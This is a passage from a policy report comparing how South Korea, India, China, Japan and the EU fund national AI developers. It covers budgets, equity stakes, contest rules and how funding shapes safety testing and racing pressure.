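It is unclear whether the deadlines shortened safety testing. The teams had about six months per round and released their models in July. The public panel then had four days, from 8 to 11 August, to try all four models, according to *독파모 2차평가 눈앞...무엇을 '평가' 해야 하나* (안, 2026). That is enough time to judge which model is pleasant to use, but not to look for rare and serious failures. LG's entry on the outside index is labelled "0803". If this is a date, LG was still updating its model five days before the panel began.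 The ministry has not published how much time or money the teams spent on safety tests. The next deadline has moved from the end of 2026 to mid-February 2027, which could give the teams more time for testing.

### What the state can still ask of the teams it dropped

When the ministry eliminates a team, it gives up its most direct means of influence over that team, the threat to take away its chips. When asked in August about help for Motif, Ryu said the company could apply to other government programmes like anyone else.

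Motif joined a group led by the telecoms company KT that was bidding to run "AI for All", a free AI service for the public. The group was one of three chosen from six applicants, according to Nam (2026), in *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*. The services will open on 15 December, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). At least half of the models in each service must be Korean ones that meet the contest's standard of independence, and no more than a fifth may be foreign, according to 서 (2026), in *이통3사·카카오 '모두의 AI' 출사표⋯네이버는 불참*. The ministry has thus applied one of its contest rules to groups led by KT and Kakao, two companies whose bids to enter the contest it rejected in 2025. It could also attach safety rules to the contracts for these services.

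Naver also sought public money again in August, when it bid jointly with several LG companies to develop a state-backed AI model for cybersecurity (최, 2026, *막오른 '보안 특화 AI' 경쟁⋯네이버클라우드·LG CNS vs SKT·업스테이지 '2파전'*). The rival bid came from SK Telecom and Upstage, which were still competing with each other for a place in the national final. Companies that expect to be partners in the next project have less reason to treat each other as enemies, and in the race models lower enmity makes developers more careful. So the contest may have created less racing pressure between the teams than its rules suggest.

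This influence only works on companies that want something from the state. Naver stayed out of AI for All, and nobody could make it take part. Kan and colleagues think Motif may have to move abroad to find money and chips. If it did, the government would have paid for part of a foreign developer's training and would have no say in what it built next. The ministry also cannot recall a model that a team has released openly, even if someone finds a serious fault in it. For companies that stay in the country but don't need state money, the government has to rely on general laws such as the AI Basic Act.

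### From a contest to one large investment

The ministry's target was 95 per cent of frontier performance, which Money Today puts at an index score of about 57. Even Motif 3 scored only 47, and the best of the remaining teams was 20 points short of the target. Officials said that competition had changed in April, when Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model.

The ministry has responded with a separate frontier AI programme with 4.7 trillion won (3.5 billion dollars) of public money, about ten times what Kan and colleagues estimate for the whole contest. Nearly all of it is for chips and training data. 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, reports that the budget proposal set aside 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens (word fragments) of data. By comparison, each team in the contest gets about 1,000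 older chips.

Ryu thinks public money and a similar amount of private investment could produce a model close to the best open ones from China, though he does not expect to match the richest American companies. He says in 안 (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*, that the companies and experts he consulted agreed South Korea had to concentrate its resources. The companies' agreement is weak evidence, since some of them would be natural candidates for the money.

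The contest gives mixed support for concentration. Motif and Upstage had the two highest index scores with models less than half the size of those from LG and SK Telecom, so a larger developer did not necessarily produce a better model. If 6.8 index points is a fair measure of how unpredictable teams are, splitting a budget among three teams beats funding one as long as each halving of compute lowers the score by less than about 3.6 points. No one has published the actual effect of halving compute, and four results from teams with unequal resources are a poor basis for estimating either number. Ryu's argument also rests on his belief that a frontier model needs far more than 1,000 chips per team.

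The ministry will buy shares instead of giving grants. The money comes from a new government fund that can lend and invest, and the state-owned Korea Development Bank will review the investment. If the state put in 5 of the 16 trillion won that Park Jeong-ha mentioned in parliament, and everyone paid the same price per share, it would own about 31 per cent. With that stake, it would need other shareholders' support to impose a costly safety measure, unless it secured special rights in advance. If private investors put in only as much as the state, it would own half.

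Officials have not decided whether to create a special purpose company, a firm set up only for this project. The choice could determine whether South Korea moves from backing a portfolio of developers to backing a single consortium. A new company combining the country's main developers would resemble Japan's Noetra, while an investment in one existing company would leave the others as independent rivals. The ministry will let single companies, consortia and special purpose entities apply, according to 凤凰网's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026).

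It is also unclear how the ministry reached its decision. Bae told parliament on 6 October that he had proposed the programme himself and that some of the discussions had no finished minutes (서, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*). Lawmakers who want to know whether companies influenced the plan therefore have less information than they should for an investment of this size.

### Two programmes at once

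The original contest continues, and the ministry plans to choose two finalists in February 2027. It still promises each of them about 1,000 chips through that year. The finalists may apply to the new frontier programme, where they have no guaranteed place, or concentrate on models for particular industries. Ryu is considering giving them some priority in the selection, because they entered the contest expecting winning to be worth something.

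Experts doubt that the two programmes will stay distinct. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to prefer the frontier model once there is one, which would leave the contest's winners with few users. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University warns against paying twice for the same data (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Bae counters that industry doesn't always need the largest model and often cares more about cost, speed and security. This is plausible for a factory or a hospital, but meeting those needs is a more modest aim than the contest's original one.

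The ministry planned to invite applications for the frontier programme as soon as parliament passed the budget and to choose the recipient as early as February, so teams may have to prepare an application while finishing their models for the last evaluation. One of the contest's judges called this confusing for the companies. If a team has to save time, a safety test worth about two points would be an obvious place to cut back.

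The budget that parliament passed on 2 December includes 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and researchers to start work on a top-level model (박, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*). The next day, company heads and academics warned that the money could end up with a few large organisations. Ko Byoung-chul of Keimyung University wants the government to publish its chip-allocation rules early and reserve some chips for small companies and universities (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*).

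The call for applications is the ministry's best opportunity to set safety conditions, because several companies still want the money and none has it yet. The ministry could require outside tests before each release and give the AI Safety Institute a veto, and make both conditions pass-or-fail, like the rule that eliminated Naver. Setting such rules will be harder once the state owns part of the winner.

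## India and China: support for many AI developers

India and China have supported far more developers than South Korea, whose science ministry decides after each round how many teams to keep. Neither India nor China has planned to eliminate any, but private investors did much to narrow the field in India.

### How India subsidises compute

In March 2024 the Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme worth 103.7 billion rupees (about 1.2 billion dollars). Rajya Sabha (2024), a reply to the upper house of parliament, gives the budget for each part:

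| Component | Billion rupees | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 45.6 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre, which develops models | 19.7 | 19.0% |
| Startup financing | 19.4 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 8.8 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 6.9 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 2.0 | 1.9% |
| Overheads | 1.0 | 1.0% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 0.2 | 0.2% |

India's government mostly rents GPUs instead of buying them. Private data-centre companies offer them through a national portal, and the state pays part of the bill for approved users. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Stack* (2026) reports that 38,000 GPUs are available and that users pay under 100 rupees (about a dollar) an hour, less than half the world price.

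Accounts differ on how much of a model developer's bill the state pays. The Press Information Bureau, India's government press office, gives a maximum of 25 per cent, through a mix of grants and equity. Other reports give 40 per cent. A person familiar with the scheme, quoted in Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*, said the 40 per cent rate was for other uses and that developers of foundation models got all their compute free.

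India's IT ministry called for model proposals in January 2025, ten days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model (*India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*). By the end of April it had received 506 proposals. It chose the Bangalore startup Sarvam first and three others soon after. By August 2026 it was backing 20 proposals, 12 for large models and eight for small ones, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). It had also approved 237 projects for subsidised compute, for a total of 9.3 million GPU-hours.

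These totals make the support look more evenly spread than it was. Even at 200 rupees an hour, 9.3 million GPU-hours would cost about 1.9 billion rupees. But Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) had already reported more than 11 billion rupees of compute subsidy in February, over 85 per cent of it for generative models. So the GPU-hour total probably omits most of what the model developers received.

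The news site ThePrint analysed 304 approvals made by October. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* cites the analysis and reports that 16 approvals for foundation-model developers account for 83 per cent of the 12.75 billion rupees committed. Those 16 average about 660 million rupees each, nearly 90 times the average for the rest. Researchers, students and fellows got 0.8 per cent of the money.

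Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan argue that subsidising a few champions cannot create an industry. Some imbalance in funding is unavoidable, because training a large model costs far more than a student's experiment. Their objection is stronger where independent researchers and small firms struggle to get any access.

The programme has also spent much less than planned. The government cut the programme's 2025–26 budget from 20 billion rupees to 8 billion and set aside 10 billion for the following year. Including the small sum spent in the first year, the three-year total is about 18 billion, or 18 per cent of the five-year total.

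### How investors narrowed the field

Private investors concentrated their money even more than the state did. Startups building AI for Indian languages raised $399 million in 2026, and $345 million of it went to Sarvam, according to *Sarvam Leads Indic AI Funding with $345 Million in 2026, Tracxn Reveals* (Das, 2026). The others raised $54 million in seven rounds, more than twice their total for the previous year, but still fell much further behind Sarvam in funding.

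The state's choice of Sarvam may have helped the company raise money by giving it cheap compute and a form of official approval. But Sarvam had released a model before the ministry picked it, and investors might have backed it anyway. Das also reports that interest in sovereign models grew after the American export-control order of June 2026.

A government that starts by funding several developers can therefore end up with something close to a national champion without deciding to have one. In South Korea, the ministry published its criteria and could have added a safety test, but investors have no duty to do either. To keep several strong developers, India would have to give more to those that investors like less, and some of them may be unpopular for good reasons.

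The smaller developers have still produced useful work. Chariot, one of the first four startups selected, released its models in November 2026. It had developed a shared alphabet for 12 Indian scripts, which lets a model apply what it learns in one language to others. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports a 5 to 8 per cent improvement in Indian languages for the same compute. The method is open source, so Sarvam can use it too. Other recipients work on speech or video. India's portfolio thus avoids some of the duplication that makes funding several developers less valuable.

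The government also expected to own 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission*. In return for subsidised compute, Sarvam had issued it debentures, a kind of debt, that must convert into shares. At the company's valuation of $1.5 billion, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. It would let taxpayers share in any success, but 2 per cent of the votes would not be enough to make Sarvam delay a release.

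### Sarvam starts selling Chinese models

In November 2026 Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that runs AI models for paying customers. It offers Sarvam's own model alongside open-weight models (whose trained weights anyone can download) from Chinese developers including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Critics objected that a company given public support to make India independent in AI was selling Chinese technology. Sarvam was already processing more than 450 billion tokens a day with one DeepSeek model, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026).

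Sarvam's founders replied that building models is expensive and the service brings in revenue to pay for it. They said private investors had paid for all the chips the service runs on, and that customers' data stays in India. The IT ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, agreed that there had been no misuse and added that government departments use open-weight models themselves, for the same reason. But *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (webindia123, 2026) quotes him as basing his conclusion about misuse partly on "what Sarvam has told us", which is weaker evidence than an audit.

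Even if Sarvam's account is accurate, the subsidy probably helped the new service indirectly, because cheap compute for training leaves a company with more private money to spend on other chips. Similarly, chips donated for safety research can free up a developer's own chips for other uses.

The service offers some protection against a cut-off. Anthropic switched off its models in June, but no foreign company can do that to a model running on Indian computers. However, Chinese developers could stop releasing new models, and Sarvam's servers still depend on American chips, as 凤凰网's *印度AI公司：我们优势很大，有能力赶上中美* (2026) notes. The better test of the subsidy will be whether Sarvam delivers the trillion-parameter model the ministry is now supporting. In October, Sarvam planned to launch it within six months.

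### Safety duties in the Indian programme

The call for proposals did mention safety. The selection criteria reproduced by Janmabhumi include fairness, reducing bias, security and compliance with data-protection law. The ministry pays developers in stages as they reach milestones, so it could in principle stop paying one that broke its commitments. But the selection criteria concern the model a company proposes to build, and do not obviously cover foreign models it later offers to customers.

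Developers keep the intellectual property in their models. Abhishek Singh, an Indian IT ministry official, said the government would "retain full autonomy" to use them for the public good, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*. That right gives public services access to the models, but it does not let officials stop a company from releasing an unsafe one.

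The safety component pays for tools, guidelines and checklists for developers to assess themselves, according to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*. Its budget is about 2.4 million dollars, while the compute budget is 223 times as large. The national AI governance guidelines of November 2025 apply more widely but are not binding law. The safety budget excludes any money developers may spend on safety themselves, but it does show how little the state planned to check for itself.

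One result of this neglect, according to Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, is that criminal marketplaces sell prompts and answers taken from companies that run AI models. The price is reportedly about $1,000 a terabyte, and the data can include passwords and details of banks' internal networks. India has no mature security standard for such companies and few startups that test them. A government that funds 20 proposals to build models could also fund several competing testers, which would increase safety investment without intensifying the race.

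There is little sign that the Indian programme itself increased racing pressure. Recipients do not compete in elimination rounds, and several work in different fields. The timing of the call suggests that DeepSeek's success made the government hurry, but it is not evidence that any developer cut its testing. Most recipients are also too far behind the world's leading developers to threaten them. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, only the gap between the top two teams matters, so funding developers this far behind does not make the leaders less careful.

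### China's national team

China began with a more orderly plan. In November 2017 its science ministry named four companies to a national AI team and gave each its own field: driverless cars for Baidu, smart cities for Alibaba, medical imaging for Tencent and speech for iFlytek. The ministry added SenseTime for computer vision in 2018 and ten more companies in 2019. Each company was supposed to build an open platform that smaller firms could use.

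The state supported many companies but chose only one national champion for each field, so in principle the champions had no reason to race each other for the same official role. This also left the state without a second supplier if a champion did badly.

The division did not last. The companies had never stopped competing in one another's markets, and large language models made the fields less important because one general-purpose model can work in many of them. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent all built such models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, whose models Sarvam now sells, did not exist when the ministry chose its first four champions. A government that assigns fields has to guess correctly which fields will matter and which companies will lead them.

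### Local governments as venture capitalists

Much of the Chinese state's money for AI came through investment funds, many of them set up by local governments. Beraja, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, compared these funds' investments between 2000 and 2023 with those of private venture capital funds. Government funds put about 184 billion dollars into 9,623 AI firms, an average of 19 million dollars each. That is enough to start a business but far too little to train a frontier model today.

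Government funds spread their money over more of the country than private funds did. They also chose firms that looked weaker at the time, but those firms later grew faster than the ones private funds chose. Private investors tended to follow the government's money, particularly when a firm looked weak and its home-town government had backed it.

One explanation is that local officials know things about local firms that distant investors do not, so their investment is a useful signal. Another is that officials favour local firms for political reasons, and state money or contracts help those firms grow. The growth figures fit both explanations, since nobody can observe how the same firms would have done without support. Either way, most of the 9,623 firms were not racing to build the most capable model, and the funds mainly widened the industry.

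Local governments have also competed to invest in the same leading developer. In March 2025 Zhipu, the company now known as Z.ai, announced investments totalling about 1.8 billion yuan (250 million dollars) from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. Like Airbus's partner governments, each had a reason to pay for a share of the work. A developer with several public shareholders is less dependent on any one of them, because it can turn to the others if one demands costly precautions.

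### Price wars and duplicated spending

Competition between Chinese developers has been fierce, but state funding does not seem to have been the main cause. In May 2024 DeepSeek, a privately financed company that grew out of a hedge fund, released a very cheap model. This started a price war that some of the country's richest companies joined. Within weeks Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97 per cent and Baidu made two of its models free.

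Low prices benefit customers but leave developers less revenue to pay for safety testing, though they are not evidence that developers have cut it. Public money could make the problem worse by keeping loss-making developers in business, which would prolong the price war. It could instead ease the problem by relieving developers of the need to cut costs. Determining which effect is larger would require figures on developers' safety spending, which they rarely publish.

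China's central government has tried to reduce duplication among local governments. In January 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, told them not to set up investment funds to attract companies to their areas. In July Xi Jinping questioned whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. In August the state planning agency warned against disorderly competition and following the crowd in AI.

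These measures may stop cities from paying for similar data centres. They would do less to slow the leading developers, which also compete for customers and have private money. The measures could even produce stronger rivals at the frontier if they lead local governments to pool their funds in fewer companies.

### Where Chinese control comes from

The Chinese government can control AI developers without funding them. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must register their algorithms and pass a security assessment if their services could influence public opinion. The rules apply to both state-backed and privately financed companies. Regulators can therefore keep a service off the market, a power they would not have if they could only threaten to withdraw grants.

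For these assessments, a technical standard published in 2024 requires developers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse. Much of the testing concerns political content, discrimination and personal data. A model could pass and still be dangerous in ways the questions do not cover, such as evading human control. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so a developer could use a very capable model for its own research without this check.

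The Communist Party's authority over companies extends beyond the written rules. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock-market listing of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. The next year a state-owned investor bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. India's expected share of Sarvam is at least as large, but reports of that deal mention no board seat. The rights attached to a stake and the state's power outside the company matter more than the size of the stake.

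This gives China much more power to oversee its developers than India has, but officials may not use that power to make AI safer. Although they can stop almost any release, they also have reasons to allow a risky one. The central government wants Chinese developers to catch up with American ones, and cities that own shares in developers profit when those companies grow.

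## Japan and the European Union: one consortium at a time

Until 2026 Japan, like India, spread its support over many AI developers. In February 2024 the industry ministry, METI, and its funding agency, NEDO, started GENIAC, a programme that helps Japanese developers pay for compute, build datasets and learn from one another. *ポスト5G情報通信システムの開発*, NEDO's list of projects under the scheme that pays for GENIAC, includes general-purpose Japanese language models and models for self-driving cars, speech, anime and drug research. METI then put far more money into a single company, Noetra. The European Union also narrowed its support, from four winners in its first contest for large AI models to one in its second.

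### Noetra and its backers

Noetra is building AI for robots and factories. Japan Industry News' *Noetra Corp. Launches R&D for Multimodal AI Model with Major Japanese Firms* reports that 44 companies and organisations have invested in it, most of them manufacturers. They are also likely customers, and their factories produce data that foreign developers would find hard to get. NEDO wants a domestic model partly so that companies can use this data without losing control of it. The government hopes to have 10 million AI-equipped robots at work by 2040, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026).

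*Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026) reports that METI will provide 387.3 billion yen in fiscal 2026 and up to 1 trillion yen over five years, with later payments tied to progress. Nearly two fifths of the money goes out in the first year, leaving an average of about 153 billion yen for each of the other four. A funder that wanted to learn about a developer before committing to it would start with a smaller sum. The early spending makes more sense if most of it is for chips, which Noetra needs before it can train large models. *Noetra Launches Japan-Made Multimodal AI Model for Robotics* (MT Newswires) reports that Noetra plans to have about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips by mid-2028, nearly three times as many as South Korea has budgeted for.

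Noetra's first model, designed to reason in Japanese, could come out before the fiscal year ends in March 2027, and the company plans to release an improved version every year after that. NEDO expected to sign the contract in late August, which leaves about seven months for the first release. A sole recipient can evidently face tight deadlines even without a domestic rival.

### A four-week call for bids

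NEDO accepted bids from 24 March to noon on 22 April 2026. Each bid had to cover the whole project, from a basic language model to one that understands physical space, along with exploratory research, so a small developer could not bid for just one part. NEDO did give extra points to bids in which smaller firms had an important role. Four weeks is little time to assemble a consortium this large, so the call favoured companies that had begun preparing earlier.

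Six judges met on 3 June and chose one bid, from Noetra and AIST, the public research institute that runs the exploratory track. NEDO's list of the judges includes academics, a McKinsey partner, an engineer from Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary and Akiko Murakami, the head of Japan's AI Safety Institute. NEDO tells losing bidders its reasons privately and does not answer questions about the review, so outsiders cannot tell whether Noetra had any rivals. South Korea's ministry, by contrast, published enough figures for others to check part of its reasoning.

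### Carbon conditions but no safety test

The NEDO judges used seven groups of criteria, including technical targets, staff experience and plans for sharing the results, but none covered testing the model for dangerous behaviour. Bidders had to identify the main risks, but NEDO's examples (technology, data and compute) were mostly risks to the project. Bidders could earn extra points for being officially certified as good employers of women or young people, but not for a safety plan. Murakami may have asked about safety anyway. Her place on the panel gave the AI Safety Institute a say only in choosing the developer, but that was more than its Korean counterpart had in any announced part of the Korean scoring.

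NEDO's conditions on carbon emissions are much more detailed, because the programme is also part of Japan's climate policy. A large emitter that takes part must set a 2030 target for its domestic emissions, have an outside body verify its figures and publish its progress every year. If it misses the target, it must buy credits or explain why. Noetra is new and probably qualifies for the lighter rules for small emitters. Even so, the design would suit AI safety well, because it covers all of a company's operations, so the company cannot comply by moving work between subsidised and unsubsidised equipment.

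The ownership rules give the state unusual control. Japanese law normally lets companies keep the intellectual property from research that the government commissions. NEDO has made an exception for the model and will own the rights, because it wants many Japanese firms to use the model as shared infrastructure. The normal rule still applies to AIST's exploratory research. India lets developers keep the rights to the models it subsidises. If Noetra failed, NEDO could give its model to another developer. But Noetra is due to start publishing the weights within Japan during the project, and owning the rights will not help NEDO recall copies.

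Japan does pay for some safety work elsewhere. NEDO's *GENIAC PRIZE* (2026) offered 800 million yen across three areas, including finding and reducing the safety risks of generative AI. The top three prizes in that area were 70, 50 and 30 million yen, and the first-year support for Noetra is about 2,600 times their total.

### The EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The EU's earlier contest, the Large AI Grand Challenge, began in November 2023. Four startups shared 1 million euros and 8 million hours of computing, according to the operators of LUMI, one of the two supercomputers the startups used.

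In February 2026 the European Commission opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which would fund a single project. According to the Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the project was to produce an open model equivalent in size to at least 400 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that would outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks. The winner would receive up to 2.5 per cent of the capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's shared supercomputer network, for one year.

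On 19 June the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Milan company Domyn, formerly iGenius. The consortium's model is to cover all 24 official EU languages, according to the Commission's announcement, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). The announcement does not include the losing bidders' names or any scores. Trabucchi, in *Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, describes the choice as geopolitical as well as technological, which is hard to confirm or refute without that information.

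The size requirement is a poor measure of ambition. A common rule of thumb for the compute that training takes is:

operations = 6 × parameters used per token × number of tokens

Training a 400-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^25 operations if every parameter is used for each token. That is about 17 million GPU-hours if each GPU performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The Commission encouraged bidders to use a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each token. If that part is a tenth, training a model with the same total number of parameters on the same number of tokens takes only about 1.7 million GPU-hours. Size also doesn't guarantee quality, as the results of South Korea's second round showed.

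The same difference affects safety rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk and therefore needs extra testing. The first of these models would be above that threshold and the second below it, although the Commission can also designate a model below it. These duties apply whether or not a developer takes public money, so the EU depends less on grant conditions than Japan does.

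The Commission both funds EUROPA and enforces the AI Act on it. In aviation, separate agencies handle funding and enforcement. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act, also held an expert forum on how to build European frontier models. The Commission has presented EUROPA as proof of European talent, so it may find it awkward to delay the model.

Euronews' *Can the EU's GenAI ambitions survive contact with reality?* (2026) warns that EU funding could be wasted on "AI-washing", meaning projects that promise innovation but deliver little, and notes that earlier EU-backed schemes had this problem. A contest with one winner and an open model should be less vulnerable to this than a scheme with hundreds of grants, because anyone can test the result, though it is more vulnerable to a single bad choice.

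### The European Future AI Lab

On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a joint non-profit laboratory with the European Commission's support. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, the laboratory has initial funding of over 1 billion euros and is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027.

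Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group behind Lidl, have promised 800 million euros over five years, according to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). The seven countries plan to add 100 million GPU-hours of public computing a year, equivalent to about 11,400 GPUs running continuously. At 2 dollars per GPU-hour, this would be worth about 200 million dollars a year, roughly as much as the private cash per year. AMD's role is a little awkward for a project meant to reduce foreign dependence, since AMD could also sell the laboratory its chips.

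The laboratory is to be a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form that lets at least three EU countries run a digital project together. It still needs approvals, which the Commission has promised to speed up, so the founders still have time to settle who can set safety rules and whether a partner that supplies money or chips also gets a vote.

Its founders do not present it as a replacement for Europe's existing developers. The Élysée says the planned research is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much compute for universities, and that support for existing companies must continue. Early plans covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), AI agents, robots and models of the physical world, according to MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*. France's Mistral, the best-known European developer, is not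 among the named founding partners. At the same summit, Mistral announced separate projects with the chip-equipment maker ASML, Airbus, BMW and Siemens, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

The laboratory could still compete with Mistral for researchers, and later for customers. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, describes a plan to hand new champions to investors once "private capital can take over". So a single public laboratory might eventually increase the number of European developers.

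### An "Airbus for AI"

Peter Altmaier, then the German economy minister, called for an Airbus for AI in the late 2010s, around the time Airbus's A380 was failing. The founders of the new laboratory repeat his central argument that no European country or company can assemble enough compute, money and talent alone.

In September 2026, a coalition including the economists Philippe Aghion and Monika Schnitzer and the former competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager made a related appeal for Europe to have 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one*. That target does not require a single champion, because many developers can share data centres. The past work of two coalition members also weighs against backing a single champion. Aghion's research linked widely spread subsidies in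 China to faster productivity growth. Vestager blocked the merger of Siemens' and Alstom's train businesses in 2019, although the French and German governments wanted a European champion.

The comparison with Airbus is weakest on the expertise the partners would bring. Airbus's partners already knew how to build aircraft. Mistral is the obvious core for a consortium of European AI developers, but McNeil (2026) writes in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* that it has not kept pace with American and Chinese companies. Merging it with weaker developers would add staff and perhaps customers, but much less of the experience needed to train a frontier model.

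AI work is also harder to share out between countries. One factory can build an aircraft's wings while another builds the fuselage, but a large training run needs tightly connected chips and one team to make the decisions. Governments would probably ask for data centres instead, and might choose sites to win votes rather than to get cheap electricity. Electricity in the EU can already cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China. Airbus could take decades to recover its costs, but a European model released two years late may have no customers.

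Supporters can reply that these are reasons to pool more money, because Europe has not yet tried the Airbus approach at the scale it needs. CFG estimated that a much larger public laboratory, a "CERN for AI", would need 30 to 35 billion euros in its first three years, about 30 times the new laboratory's initial funding.

Europe could also pool its computing without merging its developers. The EU is offering 10 billion euros towards seven "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced chips, and hopes to attract another 20 billion from private investors. If several developers can each rent enough of these chips to train a competitive model, Europe can still choose between their models.

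### If the chosen developer falls behind

| Recipient | Who decides whether to continue | Evidence | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noetra | NEDO, with outside experts, using goals set with METI | Yearly performance tests and developments elsewhere | GENIAC developers, foreign open-weight models |
| EUROPA | The Commission, if it considers a second award | The released model | Mistral, another contest |
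| European Future AI Lab | The founding states and private partners, each for its own contribution | Research results | European companies and universities |

Japan has the most formal procedure but vague goals. By March 2029 Noetra should have a model that can reason about text, images, video and sound and generate useful training data for other models. NEDO has not set a score the model must reach. It plans to choose benchmarks with METI's governing board and review them every year, because this kind of model has no established test. Yearly reviews are sensible in a fast-moving field, but they also let officials lower the target after a disappointing year. South Korea's 95 per cent target was probably too ambitious, but everyone could see that the teams had missed it. NEDO could publish a yearly comparison with the best free foreign model, since Japanese companies would otherwise use that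 model.

The timing will make it hard for the state to stop funding Noetra. NEDO's first contract with the company runs until the end of March 2028. The renewal decision comes before the programme's mid-term evaluation, planned for the following fiscal year, and a few months before Noetra expects to have all its chips. By then the state will have paid for much of the computing system and have a strong reason to finish it, which could create a soft budget constraint. Japan could soon face the same problem with Rapidus, its state-backed chipmaker.

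GENIAC, which is still running, is the natural source of a replacement for Noetra. In September 2026 it chose SB Intuitions' project to build a model for two-armed factory robots (SB Intuitions, *製造現場を自動化するロボット向けのVLA基盤モデルおよび遠隔支援システムの開発が、経済産業省とNEDOが推進する国家プロジェクトGENIACに採択*, 2026). But SB Intuitions is a subsidiary of SoftBank, a core member of Noetra. Preferred Networks, a startup that might have been a rival, has invested in Noetra and is lending it engineers (Preferred Networks, 2026). So some of the people best able to replace Noetra, or to tell METI that Noetra's results are poor, have a stake in its success. NEDO required exploratory research because it accepts that one developer, or even one country, may not have enough ideas. But it made each bidder include that research in its own bid, so Noetra helped choose the partner that is supposed to look beyond Noetra's methods.

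The Commission has an easier decision with EUROPA because the award lasts only a year, so it does not have to cancel anything or dismiss anyone. If the model is poor, the Commission can hold another contest. It will still need to decide in advance how to compare the model with its rivals, because a consortium can nearly always find some tasks on which its model beats a famous one.

The new laboratory will be the hardest to judge. Basic research can fail for years before it succeeds, and the laboratory's founders say they want projects that investors find too slow. Judging it by a yearly benchmark would push it back towards ordinary language models. Independent scientists could review its work instead, although they could not easily say whether another laboratory would have done better with the same money. Any of its seven founding countries can leave, as Britain left Airbus, but they may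 have different reasons.

### Catching up or working on something else

Of the three, EUROPA comes closest on paper to joining the frontier race, but its award is small for that purpose. Its most distinctive feature is its coverage of 24 languages. A good model for Maltese or Estonian public services would be useful even if it were well behind the best American models, and it would put little pressure on leading developers to cut their testing.

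Noetra's language model will also start well behind the leaders, but Japan may be closer to them in robotics. Racing there would create different dangers. A badly controlled robot can injure someone nearby, but people usually notice and can switch it off. Factory owners also lose money when robots fail. The SB Intuitions project includes a system that predicts failures and lets a person step in remotely, which should help sell the product. Customers have less reason to pay for protection against misuse of the underlying reasoning model once its weights are public.

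The European laboratory could affect the frontier race most if its research succeeds. It plans to work openly, so American and Chinese developers could read about a better method and apply it with far more chips. In Gan's model, open publication slows the race when every laboratory does it. If only the European laboratory publishes, the leaders gain its knowledge without sharing their own.

The laboratory's non-profit status removes the need to please investors every few months, and CFG sees it as protection against the pressure to "release or perish". But the founders are politicians who want results. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, closed the December summit by saying of the competition with the United States and China that "we want to win this race". The founders could protect the laboratory from political pressure by giving its director, or an outside safety board, the right to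 hold back a model or a finding without their consent.

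## What a second supplier does to government leverage: NASA and the Pentagon

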